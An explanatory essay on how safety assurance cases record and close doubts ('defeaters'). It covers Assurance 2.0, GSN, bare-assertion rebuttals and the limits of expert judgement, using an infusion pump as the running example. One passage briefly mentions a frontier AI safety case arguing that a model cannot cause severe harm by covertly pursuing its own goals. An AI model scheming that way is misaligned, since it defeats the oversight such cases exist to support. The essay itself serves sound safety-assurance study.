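# Weak rebuttals to recorded doubts in safety assurance cases

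## What is a defeater, and when does it count as closed?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some critical property. When that property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Some assurance cases also record reasons to doubt the argument. Engineers call each recorded doubt a defeater and an answer to it a rebuttal. A defeater is closed when someone decides to stop treating it as an active challenge. Ideally, they close it because someone has investigated the doubt and resolved it. But people can also close a defeater with a bare assertion, an expert's opinion or a promise to do the work later, which makes the record look more rigorous than it is.

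### Who writes assurance cases, and who reads them

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) compares an assurance case to a case in court. A lawyer needs evidence, such as fingerprints or witnesses, and an argument for why that evidence proves guilt. Engineers likewise need test results and an argument for why those results show that the system is safe. They usually draw the argument as a tree, with a claim such as "the system is safe" at the top. Narrower claims sit below it, for instance that the designers have eliminated hazard A and hazard B, and the evidence for each is at the bottom. Every step up the tree is an inference, which engineers often leave unstated. In this example, the step to the top claim assumes that a system without hazards A and B is safe, which is false if there is also a hazard C.

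*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the idea of a safety case with an explicit argument to the 1970s. The diagram notations came in the 1990s. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes them as a response to a series of major accidents, including the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform explosion, which killed 167 workers. After these accidents, there were calls for the designers and operators of dangerous systems to show that they had thought about safety systematically.

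The company that builds or runs the system normally writes the case. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) lists managers, business partners, assessors and the public as readers of such cases. The most important reader is often a regulator. According to Diemert's survey of industries, a nuclear facility in Canada can't get an operating licence until the regulator has accepted a safety case, and British law requires one for offshore oil and gas platforms. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has acknowledged an industry guide to assurance case reports as a requirement for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or fluids through a line into a patient. Makers of airliner software, by contrast, have mostly relied on very strict engineering processes and don't typically write assurance cases.

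### Why engineers began to record doubts

The main reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. People who write assurance cases are especially prone to it because their job is to argue in favor of the system. Diemert and colleagues point to the British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, whose safety case rested on a shared assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. Competent outside reviewers are a good defense, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that they typically review the work only occasionally, and mostly toward the end. A team that records its own doubts as it works can catch problems earlier. The record also helps later developers and assessors, who may well have the same doubts and want to know how the team dealt with them. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) base much of their argument for defeaters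 on this second benefit in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*.

Some people think the doubts don't belong in the finished document. Bloomfield and colleagues quote a colleague, Shankar, who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", and their software lets users hide the defeaters. Listing doubts also doesn't eliminate confirmation bias. Diemert and colleagues concede that it replaces the question of whether the claims support the conclusion with the question of whether we have thought of all the doubts, and that the answer to the second question needs an argument too.

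### Three kinds of defeater

One can doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. *Eliminative Induction*, a 2013 paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, gives the example of a keypad on a medical device. The claim is that the key markings are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities. The inference is that if such a review finds no ambiguities, there are none.

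A rebutting defeater goes against the claim itself by offering a counterexample: users made entry errors because they misread the markings. An undermining defeater goes against the evidence. In the keypad case, the design that the experts reviewed might not be the current design, and then their findings are about a different keypad. An undercutting defeater grants the evidence and denies that the conclusion follows. Perhaps the experts did report no ambiguities, but the review process was so poor that they would have missed them. (The vocabulary is unfortunate here. A rebutting defeater is a doubt, whereas a rebuttal is an answer to a doubt.)

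Suppose a manufacturer claims that its infusion pump sounds an alarm whenever the line is blocked. The pump passed all 200 of the manufacturer's bench tests. A reviewer then records a defeater: the tests included no partial blockages.

The reviewer's point is that a pump that detects complete blockages but misses partial ones would also have passed all 200 tests. In the scheme of Goodenough and colleagues, this is an undercutting defeater, because she doesn't dispute the 200 passes and hasn't found a pump that stayed silent, which would make it a rebutting defeater. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the class "validity of evidence" for a very similar doubt about a small drone, whose maximum safe wind speed came from tests without turbulent winds. The label probably doesn't matter much, as long as the person who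 answers the doubt understands what it is about. Proof that the engineers ran the 200 tests correctly would not answer it, and neither would 200 more tests of the same sort.

### Two methods built around doubt

Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a claim by listing the reasons to doubt it and removing them. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one could establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, turned this into a way of assessing assurance cases. They combined it with work in philosophy and artificial intelligence on defeasible reasoning, whose conclusions hold only until new information upsets them. The basic form of such reasoning is "if E, then usually C, unless R, S, T…", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and each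 item after "unless" is a defeater. The list ends in dots because nobody can ever complete it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. In the keypad example they eliminate four of six doubts, which they write as 4|6 and read as "four out of six". They do not treat this as a fraction or as the probability that the claim is true, and they care mostly about the two remaining doubts, that the test users and the conditions of use may have been atypical. On this view, a successful test adds confidence only once somebody can say which doubt it removes.

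Bloomfield and Rushby set out the Assurance 2.0 method in their 2020 manifesto, partly in response to autonomous systems that depend on machine learning. It keeps the traditional positive argument, in which evidence supports claims and claims support a conclusion, but makes the standard stricter. Each step should be deductive wherever possible, so that the claims below guarantee the claim above rather than merely suggest it. The case as a whole should be "indefeasible", meaning that its authors have dealt with every doubt they know of and are sure that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubt will always remain, and the method allows this if the authors know about it, have examined it and have consciously accepted it. Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards: just as safety engineers search a system for hazards and log them, a case's authors should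 search the argument for defeaters and document what they did about each.

Eliminative argumentation proceeds by removing doubts, whereas most defeaters in Assurance 2.0 are critiques recorded alongside the argument. Each of these defeaters can have a subcase, a smaller argument that shows whether the doubt is true or false. But Bloomfield and colleagues describe how to make an eliminative argument within Assurance 2.0, by attaching to a claim a defeater that states its exact negation and then refuting that defeater.

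Safety cases for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, have begun to use defeaters as well. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks, and provides a checklist of defeaters for arguments of that type. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined a real case, Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. They praised the company for being unusually open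 about some of the possible defeaters, but listed unresolved defeaters among the case's faults.

### The status labels

Each method has its own labels for what became of a doubt. The table gives the main ones, with the pump as the example.

| Label | Method | Meaning | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Assurance 2.0 | A subcase shows that the doubt is false. | The test logs do contain partial blockages, and the reviewer had overlooked them. |
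| Sustained (or "confirmed") | Assurance 2.0 | A subcase shows that the doubt is true, so the argument, and perhaps the system, must change. | The logs confirm that nobody tested a partial blockage. |
| Addressed | Assurance 2.0 | The doubt was true, and the authors say that a change has overcome it. | The engineers test partial blockages, fix whatever they find and revise the case. |
| Residual | Assurance 2.0 | Nobody has refuted the doubt, and the authors accept it as tolerable and explain why. | The authors leave the gap and argue that the remaining risk is small. |
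| "OK" | Eliminative argumentation | The authors accept a piece of evidence without further doubt. | The authors accept a report of new tests on partial blockages. |
| "Res" | Eliminative argumentation | A doubt remains, and the authors accept it. | The gap stays in the case, marked as residual. |
| "UNA" | Eliminative argumentation | The evidence is unavailable. | The case cites tests on partial blockages, but there are no results. |

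The two sets of labels don't match exactly, because "OK" and "UNA" describe pieces of evidence and the Assurance 2.0 labels describe doubts. "OK" under a defeater means that the case authors were satisfied with the evidence, and readers have to work out from the rest of the diagram whether that evidence resolves the doubt. The two methods also treat residual doubts differently. Bloomfield and colleagues want a written justification that the risk is tolerable, based on how likely the problem is and how bad it would be. Diemert and colleagues use "Res" for doubts that the case authors consider acceptable "without further argument". In their sample case, which argues that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow, they leave two doubts about the weather evidence unanswered and mark both "Res".

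"Sustained" should be a temporary status. Bloomfield and colleagues treat a sustained defeater as serious because it means that the argument is unsound and the system may be unsafe. Once the case's authors have revised the argument, they can mark the defeater as addressed, so that the software treats it as a comment, and add a description of the original problem and its solution. Or they can rework the subcase so that it refutes the doubt as applied to the revised argument. The second option takes more effort, but it leaves readers an argument to check, whereas the first may leave only the authors' account of what they did.

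### Closure is a decision

In Assurance 2.0, a defeater stays active until somebody refutes it or explicitly accepts it as a residual risk. An addressed defeater becomes a comment and is no longer active. A case with any active defeaters is "open". The software can determine from the defeaters' labels whether a case is open or closed, but people must judge whether a subcase is good enough to refute a doubt, or whether a risk is small enough to tolerate.

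Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge in their 2013 paper that one can always raise another doubt, yet "at some point, we decide" that the list is long enough and the answers good enough. They stop when a claim or defeater has become so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible. They apply this rule to the doubt that the keypad review was deficient. They answer it with the claim that the review followed accepted practice, and they close the doubt because they have no doubts about that claim, though they attach no evidence to it. This is only an illustration in a four-page paper, and for a real keypad the claim might be easy to verify. Still, the doubt counts as eliminated, and toward the 4|6, on their judgment alone.

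The word "resolved" can mislead in a similar way. Diemert and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "resolve" to mean reducing a doubt to an acceptable level, since eliminating it is often impossible. That is reasonable in engineering practice, but a resolved doubt may still be partly true. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers, concludes that engineers track defeaters inconsistently and document them poorly, and proposes a standard form for recording them. The form's suggested statuses are "open", "mitigated" and "residual", none of which means that the doubt turned out to be false.

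People can close a defeater without refuting it. For the pump, "closed" could mean that the logs proved the reviewer wrong, or that she was right and the engineers have since run the missing tests. It could also mean that she was right, nobody ran any tests, and a manager decided that the hospital could accept the risk. A reader who sees only the word "closed" can't tell which happened, and in the last case the pump may still stay silent when a line is partly blocked.

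## How can a bare assertion close a recorded doubt?

Assurance 2.0 comes with software, Clarissa/ASCE, that works out which claims in a case still stand once somebody has recorded a doubt. It is a research prototype from a project led by Honeywell, and it builds on ASCE, Adelard's commercial editor for assurance cases. Bloomfield and colleagues set out its rules in their 2024 report. The rules are strict about open doubts, since anyone can put a claim in question without offering evidence. They are much more lenient about closing doubts, because the software accepts several kinds of input from the case's authors without checking them.

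### What an open doubt does to a claim

Each claim in the case has one of three values: true, false or unsupported. An unsupported claim lacks a complete and unchallenged argument, but it isn't necessarily wrong. The software starts at the bottom of the tree and works upward. A claim with nothing below it is unsupported. A claim that describes a piece of evidence, such as "the pump passed 200 bench tests", is true if the evidence is there. A claim higher up is true if all the claims directly below it are true, and otherwise it is unsupported. Many steps also have a "sideclaim", a condition the step depends on (for instance, that the list of hazards is complete), which must also be true.

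A defeater also contains a claim, and the software gives that claim a value in the same way. If the value is false, the defeater has no effect on the rest of the case. If the value is true or unsupported, the claim the defeater targets becomes unsupported, however much evidence it has, and so do the claims that depend on it.

In the pump example, the reviewer attaches the defeater "the tests included no partial blockages" to the step from the 200 tests to the claim that the pump sounds an alarm whenever the line is blocked. The claim immediately becomes unsupported, without her having to prove anything. Even "I think there is something wrong here" would be enough, because the software is built on the assumption that a defeater, if true, damages its target. But she can't make the claim false this way, because the pump may still detect partial blockages even if nobody tested them.

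### Why it is hard to show that a doubt is false

To clear the reviewer's defeater by argument, the engineers must get it evaluated as false, but most steps in an argument can't produce that value. Suppose a broken speaker would make the pump's alarm fail. Concluding that the alarm will work because the speaker does would be a mistake, since the alarm could fail for some other reason. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent. To avoid it, the rules for ordinary steps mark the claim above a false claim as unsupported rather than false.

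There are two ways around this. One is counter-evidence, which contradicts the claim it sits under. Test logs that list partial blockages would be counter-evidence to the reviewer's defeater if they discriminate strongly enough between her doubt and its opposite. The other is an exact defeater, whose claim is the strict negation of the claim or defeater it points to. If the exact defeater is true, its target is false, and vice versa. If it is unsupported, so is its target. The engineers could therefore point an exact defeater at the reviewer's doubt, claiming "the tests did include partial blockages", and try to show that this is true. The software can't tell whether one English sentence negates another, so the case's authors select an option to declare that it does.

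An ordinary second-level defeater, or doubt about the doubt, would not be enough. Even if true, it would only make the reviewer's defeater unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks the claim. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' detailed rules, only an exact defeater can refute another defeater, although their introduction describes any second-level defeater with a good subcase as refuting the first.

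They illustrate the rules with a newly installed electric light. The main argument is that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. Somebody then objects that each may work now but fail soon. The authors answer the worry about the bulb with an exact defeater, the claim that the bulb has a long life, and with evidence that it is an LED. But they have no answer yet for the switch or the wiring, so the objection as a whole stays unsupported, and so does the claim that the light is OK. This seems right, because the original argument did overlook future failures.

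However, the rules as written would give the same result even if the authors had also refuted the worries about the switch and the wiring. A doubt that divides into several alternatives can come out true or unsupported but never false, for the good reason that the list of alternatives might be incomplete. The authors would therefore have to rebuild their answer around an exact defeater higher up. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, concede that it "can be tedious to fully refute a defeater", and allow authors to stop partway.

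### Where the software takes the authors' word

The people writing an assurance case can also set some values directly. If they designate a claim as an assumption, it counts as true. If they accept a defeater as a residual doubt, it counts as false, just as if they had refuted it. If they mark a defeater as addressed, the software treats it and its subcase as a comment. Bloomfield and colleagues expect a written justification for each of these choices, but the software doesn't evaluate the content of these justifications.

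The software also checks only whether evidence is present, not whether it is any good. Bloomfield and colleagues separate what a piece of evidence is from what it means. "The pump passed 200 bench tests" is a claim of the first type, and the test report is enough to establish it. "The pump sounds an alarm whenever the line is blocked" is a claim about what the tests mean, so it needs a further step in the argument and a written explanation of why that step works.

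The software then treats the step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues considered giving each step a box for reviewers to tick once they were satisfied. They preferred defeaters because reviewers can use them to record why they think a step is unsound. This helps when somebody objects, but a step without a defeater looks the same whether several experts have examined it or nobody has read it.

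All of this applies to rebuttals too, because a defeater's subcase benefits from the same presumptions as the main argument. A poor rebuttal keeps a doubt closed until somebody raises a doubt about the rebuttal itself.

### Closing the pump doubt in four ways

Suppose first that the engineers accept the reviewer's point and run 50 new tests with partial blockages, and the alarm sounds every time. They add the results to the main argument and answer her doubt with an exact defeater, "the tests did include partial blockages". The new test log supports this defeater, so it is true. That makes her defeater false and the claim about the alarm true again.

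Now suppose nobody runs any new tests. One engineer thinks some of the original 200 tests must have involved partial blockages, because the clamp doesn't always close the line completely. He attaches the same exact defeater, but supports it with an assumption that the old tests covered partial blockages. Assumptions count as true, so the exact defeater is true, the reviewer's doubt is false and the claim about the alarm is true. Bloomfield and colleagues describe combining an exact defeater with an assumption as a way for authors to set a claim to false. They discuss it alongside temporary assumptions, which let authors explore an unfinished case. But the propagation rules don't make assumptions expire, so one could easily remain in the finished case.

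In a third version, a manager accepts the gap as a residual doubt. The software sets the doubt to false, and the claim about the alarm is true. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is odd to become confident that a system has no faults by ignoring doubts that might reveal them. They justify this by saying the risk is too small to matter. They ask authors to rate each such doubt as significant, minor or negligible. Authors may not leave a significant doubt as residual, and they must monitor the number of minor ones, since ten might be acceptable but a hundred might not. A silent pump sounds like a significant risk, so the manager is probably misusing the label, but the software relies on people to enter the rating.

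Bloomfield and Rushby also give a formula that brings the ignored doubts back into the picture. For a logically valid argument:

P(claim is false) ≤ P(gaps in the reasoning) + P(misleading evidence) + P(misapplied steps)

Each term on the right is the combined probability of one type of residual doubt. The formula holds because, if the argument is valid, the claim can be false only if at least one of these doubts is correct. Suppose the manager estimates a 5% chance that the missing partial blockages conceal a fault and a 1% chance that the test results are misleading, and has no other doubts. Then the claim could have up to a 6% chance of being false, even though the diagram shows it as true. The result is only as accurate as the estimates, and the formula assumes that the list of residual doubts is complete.

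Finally, the engineers could mark the doubt as addressed without changing anything. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow this label when a full refutation would be tedious. Once authors are satisfied that a defeater is wrong, they may leave the refuting subcase incomplete and apply the label by hand, "with suitable narrative explanation". "Discussed with the test team, no concern" is not a suitable explanation, but an engineer who writes it still turns the doubt into a comment, and the claim about the alarm still counts as true.

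| How the team closes the doubt | What the answer rests on | Value of the doubt | Value of the alarm claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tests | Results from 50 partial blockages | False | True |
| Assumption | One engineer's belief about the old tests | False | True |
| Residual doubt | A manager's view that the risk is small | False | True |
| "Addressed" | A short note | None, as it is now a comment | True |

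Only the new tests give a reason to think that the pump detects partial blockages. A careful reader could see this by opening the defeater and checking what lies beneath it, but the value passed up the tree is the same in all four versions, so someone who looks only at the top of the case will see no difference. Gohar and colleagues want their standard form to include the reason for dismissing a doubt, the reliability of the evidence behind the answer, and the history of the decision across reviews. That would make the four versions easier to tell apart, although an engineer could still fill in the form with bare assertions. The researchers have so far tried the form on only two example systems and have not yet studied how people use it.

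### Answering "not A" with "not not A"

Bloomfield and colleagues warn against answering a defeater by merely negating it. Suppose a reviewer challenges claim A, that the alarm always sounds, with the defeater "not A", and the engineers respond with "not not A". In classical logic the two negations cancel, so the engineers have only repeated A, and "we have achieved nothing". Bloomfield and colleagues advise basing each new defeater on a different concern, and usually disputing something specific in the argument for the defeater above it. For example, if the reviewer supports "not A" by claiming that the pressure sensor responds too slowly, the engineers can measure its response time.

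An exact defeater aimed at "not A" is by definition "not not A". Its value depends on what supports it. The 50 new tests add new facts to the case, while the assumption about the old tests only contradicts the reviewer. The propagation rules treat the two alike, because a claim counts as true whether it rests on an assumption or on evidence.

Bloomfield and colleagues reply that an argument's logical form is separate from its soundness. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whatever they mean, and sound if the premises are also true. "All infusion pumps detect partial blockages, and this is an infusion pump, so it detects partial blockages" is valid, but nobody should rely on it without checking the first premise. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain that their method tests validity by checking the diagram's structure. Everything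 must connect to a single top claim, and every branch must end in something permitted, such as evidence, an assumption or an accepted residual doubt. People must judge soundness, and they can never be certain that the premises are true.

I find this reply fair but incomplete. Every logical system has to start from premises that can't be checked within it, and Assurance 2.0 requires much more than validity before anyone deploys a system. An assessor who read the engineer's assumption and asked for his reasons would probably reject it.

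In practice, however, the two checks are less separate. The software records unsoundness only through defeaters, and Bloomfield and colleagues consider this an advantage because it removes the need for a separate soundness check. If nobody objects to a bad premise, the case passes. "True" on the diagram therefore means that the pieces fit together and that nobody has an open objection.

Readers could easily take it to mean more than that. Barrett and colleagues, who recommend the method for frontier AI, describe Clarissa as automatically enforcing its core principles and "helping to ensure the validity and soundness" of arguments. The software can help with soundness by limiting authors to a few types of step and prompting them for sideclaims, but it can't check whether an assumption about an AI model is true.

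### How the Goal Structuring Notation handles doubts

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing assurance cases that originated at the University of York. It calls claims "goals" and references to evidence "solutions". A volunteer group, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, maintains the rules. Its current edition, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), added a "dialectic extension" for recording doubts. Authors draw a dashed arrow from a doubt to the part of the argument it challenges, and put a cross over anything the doubt defeats. The group's slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), link the new symbols to Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the Nimrod crash and criticised bias in safety cases.

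Under GSN, the person who raises a doubt has more to do. A challenge in the form of a claim is complete only once somebody has developed an argument for it and supplied evidence. The pump reviewer would have to go through the logs and show that they contain no partial blockages. The same applies to an answer in the form of a claim, so the engineer's unsupported assumption would not be a complete answer either. In this respect GSN is stricter about rebuttals than the Assurance 2.0 rules. But the guidance leaves teams a lot of choice. In its worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as somebody draws it, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group notes that other teams may prefer to investigate first.

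The larger difference is in how damage spreads after a defeat. In Assurance 2.0, the software carries it upward automatically. In GSN, how far it spreads is "a matter for expert judgement". In one of the standard's examples, a goal has three supporting goals, and one of them is defeated. The Working Group judges that the main goal is still valid, though weaker, because the other two still support it. Assurance 2.0 would treat the main goal as unsupported, because it requires a claim to have the support of all its subclaims. In another example, a challenge defeats the reasoning that connects a goal to the evidence below it. The goal now has no support, but it is not marked with a cross because the experts still consider it true. The authors are supposed to repair this before they finish the case.

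The GSN approach has some merit, because claims often still hold after one piece of evidence is lost, and an expert can recognize this when a mechanical rule can't. But it also leaves room for bare assertion. An expert could agree with the pump reviewer that the tests are incomplete, decide that this doesn't affect the claim about the alarm, and leave that claim without a cross. The Working Group recommends that authors record their reasons for such decisions, but it suggests putting them in the text that accompanies the diagram, so anyone who looks only at the diagram will miss them.

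### Have the tools changed?

In May 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues noted that Clarissa/ASCE did not yet support reasoning with false claims, so part of their scheme was still a design. However, the companion report from the same month describes a plugin that shows which defeaters are refuted. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the analysis of Assurance 2.0 cases with s(CASP), a logic programming engine. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this sort of engine suitable because it distinguishes a claim that has not been proved from one that has been proved false, which is roughly the difference between "unsupported" and "false".

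Other tools have added support for defeaters. Adelard advertises full support for version 3 of GSN in ASCE on its *Goal structuring notation* page. The open-source program gsn2x, which draws GSN diagrams from text files, used to list the dialectic extension as "not planned" on its *Standard support* page. It now supports the extension, and users mark an element as defeated by typing "defeated: true", according to its *Dialectic Extension* page. *Certus* (2025) presents a language for calculating confidence in a case, where a defeater lowers confidence in the claim above it. Users write their own formulas, and the program checks them against 12 rules for how defeaters should be treated.

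These features are useful, but none of them tests whether the answer to a doubt is true. *Certus* checks the formulas, and gsn2x leaves the decision entirely to whoever types the line.

### What bare assertions look like

People therefore have to recognize a bad answer by reading it, and research on bad arguments in safety cases can help. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues described in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* how two of them had read three real safety cases looking for faulty reasoning. They found 29 fallacies in a case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, 14 in a preliminary case for a unified European air traffic system, and two in a case for storing radioactive waste under Switzerland. These counts are rough. Only four of the 29 fallacies in the first case were spotted by both readers, partly because one of them stopped marking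 a mistake that kept recurring. The readers judged only the arguments, not the safety of the systems.

They compiled a list of 33 fallacies likely to appear in safety arguments, drawing on this exercise and five existing lists. They were writing before defeaters became common, and they left out some fallacies that concern refutations, which "seldom appear in safety cases". But a rebuttal is also an argument, and at least three of the listed fallacies would work well for closing a doubt without answering it.

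The simplest way is to restate the claim. An engineer might tell the pump reviewer that the tests were adequate because the alarm detects every kind of blockage. But the tests were supposed to establish that the alarm does this. Greenwell and colleagues call this a circular argument. GSN doesn't allow loops in a diagram, which prevents the most obvious cases, but an author can still write the same claim in two boxes with different words.

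An assertion can also close a doubt by answering a different one. The engineer might point out that the pump gave no false alarms in the 200 tests. This could be true and well documented, but the reviewer is worried about missed alarms. The European aircraft case included a claim that there was sufficient direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. Of the four claims offered in support, three stated only that aspects of the training had been specified. Mistakes of this sort accounted for 16 of the 29 fallacies in that case, though nearly all of them repeated a single inference. They may be especially easy to overlook in a rebuttal, because the evidence is genuine and a check for its presence will succeed.

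The engineer could also presume the pump is safe until somebody proves otherwise, for instance by replying that no hospital has ever reported a missed partial blockage. Greenwell and colleagues call this arguing from ignorance. They make an exception for authors who have searched thoroughly for evidence against their claim and found none. If the manufacturer had examined many partly blocked lines in hospitals and confirmed that the alarm sounded each time, the lack of failures would support the engineer's claim. Without such a search, the lack of reports is weak support, because nurses may not notice when an alarm fails to sound.

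The GSN standard contains an answer like this in a hypothetical case for an insulin pump. The doubt is that patients might alter the pump while using it. Part of the answer is that the patients are "generally considered responsible" and that there are no reports of tampering, with no mention of anyone having looked for it. The other part is that the pump's internal checks would have a high probability of revealing tampering. This part is much stronger because engineers could test it by tampering with a pump.

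## When is expert judgement enough to close a doubt?

Every method described so far relies on people to decide whether an answer to a doubt is good. In Assurance 2.0, someone has to judge whether evidence is strong enough to support a claim, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that authors may do this informally. More rules wouldn't remove the need for judgement. If the pump company decided that 50 tests were enough to close a doubt about partial blockages, someone would still have to decide whether those tests resembled what happens in hospitals.

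Engineers also rely mostly on human readers in practice. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who work with assurance cases. All 19 used review to decide whether to believe a case, 12 used defeaters, nine used checklists and only two used quantitative methods. The researchers interviewed people they could easily reach, so the proportions may not hold across the industry. Diemert also develops a method based on defeaters, so the people he can easily reach may be more likely than most to use them. The counts also don't show whether review catches bad rebuttals.

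### Judging the evidence, or replacing it

Suppose the pump engineers have run their 50 tests with partial blockages, and a specialist in infusion lines reads the report. She writes that the tests cover the clots and kinks that nurses commonly see, and that even the smallest blockage raised the pressure well above the level that triggers the alarm. This is expert judgement, because someone without her experience might not know which blockages are common. Judgement like this can reasonably close a doubt, because she has explained what she relied on and another specialist could read the same report and disagree with her.

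Now suppose nobody ran the tests, and the rebuttal reads "senior engineers consider partial blockages covered". This rebuttal offers opinion in place of evidence, so someone who wants to disagree has nothing to examine except the engineers' seniority.

An experienced engineer may notice something real without being able to explain it, and Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, allow that experts may hold information they can't fully put into words. This is a good reason to listen to an engineer who has a bad feeling about an alarm, since the worst outcome is an unnecessary test. It is a much weaker reason to accept an engineer's feeling that the alarm is fine, because closing the doubt usually means nobody will look any further.

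### Walton's six questions

In his 1997 book *Appeal to Expert Opinion*, the philosopher Douglas Walton studied arguments that a claim is plausibly true because an expert in the relevant field asserts it. He thought such arguments were often reasonable but could be defeated, like the "if E, then usually C" reasoning behind eliminative argumentation. He proposed six critical questions for testing them. If someone asks one and nobody can answer it, the appeal loses its force.

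| Walton's question | Applied to "senior engineers consider partial blockages covered" |
|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is this person as an expert? | The rebuttal doesn't name anyone. "Senior" may only mean that they have worked there for a long time. |
| Field: is the claim in this person's field? | The claim is about how a pressure sensor responds to a partly blocked line. A senior software engineer may know little about that. |
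| Opinion: what exactly did the person say? | "Covered" could mean that the tests included partial blockages, or that the design ought to handle them. |
| Trustworthiness: is this person a reliable source? | The engineers may have designed the pump themselves, or have a deadline to meet. |
| Consistency: do other experts agree? | The reviewer who raised the doubt presumably doesn't. |
| Backup evidence: what evidence does the person have? | The rebuttal gives none. |

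The question of what the engineers meant is probably enough to reopen the doubt. If they meant that the 200 original tests included partial blockages, the team can check the logs and doesn't need an opinion. If they meant that the design should cope with partial blockages, they haven't answered the reviewer, who was objecting to the tests.

Suppose the company improves the rebuttal by naming three specialists in pressure sensing who have no stake in the pump and who all wrote that the alarm will detect any blockage of more than 40%. That is a good reason to believe the claim, but a careful reader would still ask how the specialists worked it out. If they reply with a calculation of the pressure behind a 40% blockage, other engineers can check it, and it matters much less who the specialists are. The question about backup evidence is therefore the most important of the six for a safety case.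 The other five help readers decide how far to trust an expert whose reasoning they can't see, but the people writing a safety case can usually ask the expert to show that reasoning.

### What experts are good at judging

Walton's questions don't show how often experts are right. To investigate this, Rae and Alexander synthesised existing studies from psychology, economics and forecasting, focusing on one task, estimating the risk of major accidents. They conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, "but only for well understood local causal mechanisms".

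An engineer who understands how pressure builds behind an obstruction can work out what a sensor will detect. Rae and Alexander think experts have the greatest advantage in problems like this, which involve a few physical laws from a single field, and the least advantage when it is unclear what the problem includes. Even this is disputed, and they cite the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who argued that a little knowledge of a field helps people make forecasts but that further expertise adds nothing.

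Experts do much worse at estimating how likely a rare event is. In one study that Rae and Alexander describe, insurance underwriters judged the risk of death from various causes, a task close to their daily work, and did only slightly better than lay people. Even this small advantage disappears when nobody knows the answer in advance, as in any real safety assessment. Experts then tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

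Rae and Alexander give two reasons for this. Major accidents are so rare that experts have few comparable cases to learn from, and the cases they remember may mislead them. Experts also get almost no feedback. People become good at a task by practicing it and finding out when they were wrong, but an engineer who estimates that a system will fail once in ten million hours will probably never find out. Rae and Alexander argue that an expert who gives such a number is endorsing the design and the process behind it, even if the endorsement looks like a measurement.

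For the pump, this means the same engineer could judge one question well and another poorly. She can probably say whether a line that is 60% blocked will trigger the alarm, and a bench test would show whether she is right. But how often the alarm will miss a partial blockage in hospitals depends on the drugs, the patients and how nurses set up the lines, and she may know no more about those than anybody else. We can't tell from the word "covered" which of the two questions the senior engineers thought they were answering.

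Rae and Alexander describe a review by Rowe and Wright of eight studies that compared experts with lay people. None measured whether anyone's risk estimates were accurate, and the two groups often differed in age, gender or education as well as in expertise. The studies therefore don't prove that experts are bad at estimating risk. But the experts often disagreed with each other, so many of them must have been wrong.

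### Asking several experts

If one expert is unreliable, a company could ask several. The many formal procedures for doing this are known as structured elicitation. The simplest is to ask each expert separately and average their answers.

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel. If t is the true value, x₁ to xₙ are the estimates, and m is their average, then:

|m − t| ≤ (|x₁ − t| + … + |xₙ − t|) / n

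The average of several estimates is never further from the true value than the individual estimates are on average. Suppose the alarm misses 10 of every 100 partial blockages. One engineer estimates 4 and another 14, so they are wrong by 6 and 4, or 5 on average. The average of their estimates is 9, which is wrong by only 1. Rae and Alexander cite Clemen's 1989 review of the experimental literature, in which combining forecasts always improved them and often beat the best individual forecaster.

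However, averaging only helps if the estimates fall on both sides of the truth. Suppose the two engineers estimate 2 and 4. They are now wrong by 8 and 6, or 7 on average, and the average of their estimates, 3, is also wrong by 7. Asking ten more engineers wouldn't help either if they were all too optimistic.

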